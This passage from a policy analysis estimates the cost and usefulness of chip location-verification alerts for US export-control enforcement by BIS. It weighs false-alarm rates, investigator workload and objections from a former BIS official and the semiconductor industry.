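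The cost of handling the 104,400 alerts depends heavily on the order of the steps. Sending an inspector for each one would cost about $1 billion and find 4,500 chips worth $135 million. A $1,000 walkthrough for each alert, followed by visits for the 9,045 still under suspicion, would cost $195 million, which is more than the $122 million price of the chips it would confirm. If each of the 5,000 sites needed only one walkthrough session, at $2,000, the total would fall to about $100 million, and grouping the visits would lower it further.

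Fines could make the benefit larger than the price of the chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost, according to Sheppard Mullin. BIS's 2026 budget request gives a long-run average of $3.3 million per agent per year, which fits that claim, but penalties vary a lot from year to year. Civil penalties and criminal fines in the previous fiscal year totaled about $11.5 million, or roughly $77,000 per investigator, well below what an investigator costs. In calendar 2025, BIS reported $324 million in penalties, about $2.2 million per investigator. A large penalty also requires a defendant within reach of US law, and a shell company in a third country may not be.

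When every agent already has 19 leads waiting, an alert is worth investigating only if it is more promising than the lead it would displace, even if the investigation would pay for itself.

### Would false alerts swamp enforcement?

Gregory Dunlap, who ran BIS's Los Angeles field office until May 2025 and then joined the law firm Akin, thinks that they would waste its time. In Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement*, he predicted many "false positives" and said BIS would have to investigate "each time that a company reports something". He would rather give BIS more money, strengthen end-use monitoring and have companies vet their customers better. Spelled out, with the unstated steps added, the argument is:

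1. Location checks will produce many false alerts.
2. Companies will pass them on to BIS.
3. BIS will have to investigate every report.
4. BIS has no agents to spare, so this will take time from other work.
5. The other work finds more smuggling for the same effort.

The arithmetic supports the prediction of many false alerts. At all three assumed false-alarm rates, weekly location checks would produce more false alerts in a year than BIS conducts end-use checks, unless the operator retried failed checks or grouped the alerts. Dunlap is also right that agents have no time to spare. He said many have about 30 cases at once, and the Office of Inspector General found that BIS had closed only 7 of 290 Russia and Belarus cases opened over two fiscal years.

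Whether companies would pass on raw alerts depends on how the final law and the Commerce Department's rules define the "credible information" that exporters must report. If one failed check counted as credible, Dunlap's fear would be justified. If the rules let exporters repeat the check, look for a shared fault and review the records before reporting, BIS would see a small fraction of the alerts.

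BIS does not follow up on all of its own findings, so the claim that it must investigate every report is the weakest step in the argument. The Office of Inspector General reviewed 38 end-use checks with results bad enough to require an investigative lead, and found that nobody had opened one for 7 of them. An agency that can't follow up on everything has to rank its cases. A false alert that ranks low takes little of its time, but true alerts may be ranked low too.

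The same audit gives a rough benchmark for how often investigators' other work finds smuggling. Of 676 end-use checks related to Russia and Belarus, 38 (5.6%) found signs of a violation. Officials couldn't complete another 94, for example because they couldn't find the business. The table applies different hit rates to the 1,840 checks BIS made in 2025, assuming that each visit resolves one alert or one transaction.

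| How BIS picks its 1,840 targets | Expected hits |
|---|---|
| Random chips, 0.1% diverted | 2 |
| Location alerts, 0.1% diverted, 2% false-alarm rate | 79 |
| BIS's own targeting, at the Russia and Belarus rate | 103 |
| Location alerts, 1% diverted, 2% false-alarm rate | 575 |
| Location alerts, 0.1% diverted, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 872 |

Even the worst alerts would be nearly as productive as BIS's own targeting, and the others would be several times better. The comparison is loose, since a hit in the audit could be any kind of violation and might involve a whole shipment, while a hit from a location alert could be a single chip. But it doesn't suggest that end-use checks are a better use of time than following up alerts. BIS could also combine the two by using alerts to decide where to send its officers.

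Brass and Aarne make essentially this case in their paper for IAPS. They argue that location checks would help authorities focus their resources, even though a sudden change in a chip's delay might come from a new network route. Such a change would be a reason to look further, and they expect regulators to monitor groups of chips that share a buyer or shipping company. Avellar and Grunewald add that a check doesn't have to be impossible to evade, as long as it makes evasion more expensive.

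The arithmetic supports the claim that alerts would help investigators focus, since even the least precise alerts are far better than random picks. It doesn't show how much evasion would cost smugglers, or that BIS could handle the work the alerts would create. BIS could handle that work only if someone else did the first review and BIS were free to leave weak cases alone.

The semiconductor industry raises a different objection, that tracking mandates are "untested." It is right that little is known about the error rates, because none of the published tests was large enough to show a false-alarm rate near 4 in a million. According to the CAIS Action Fund, trade associations have asked that the technology be "validated at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Fund replies that the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of it as evidence.

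Both sides have a point, since only a large fleet can provide enough independent checks to measure such a low rate. A mandate could begin with a trial period in which companies record alerts and investigate a random sample, without having to report every failed check to BIS. The trial period would also show how often chips at the same site fail together, and therefore how much grouping their alerts could reduce the number of cases.
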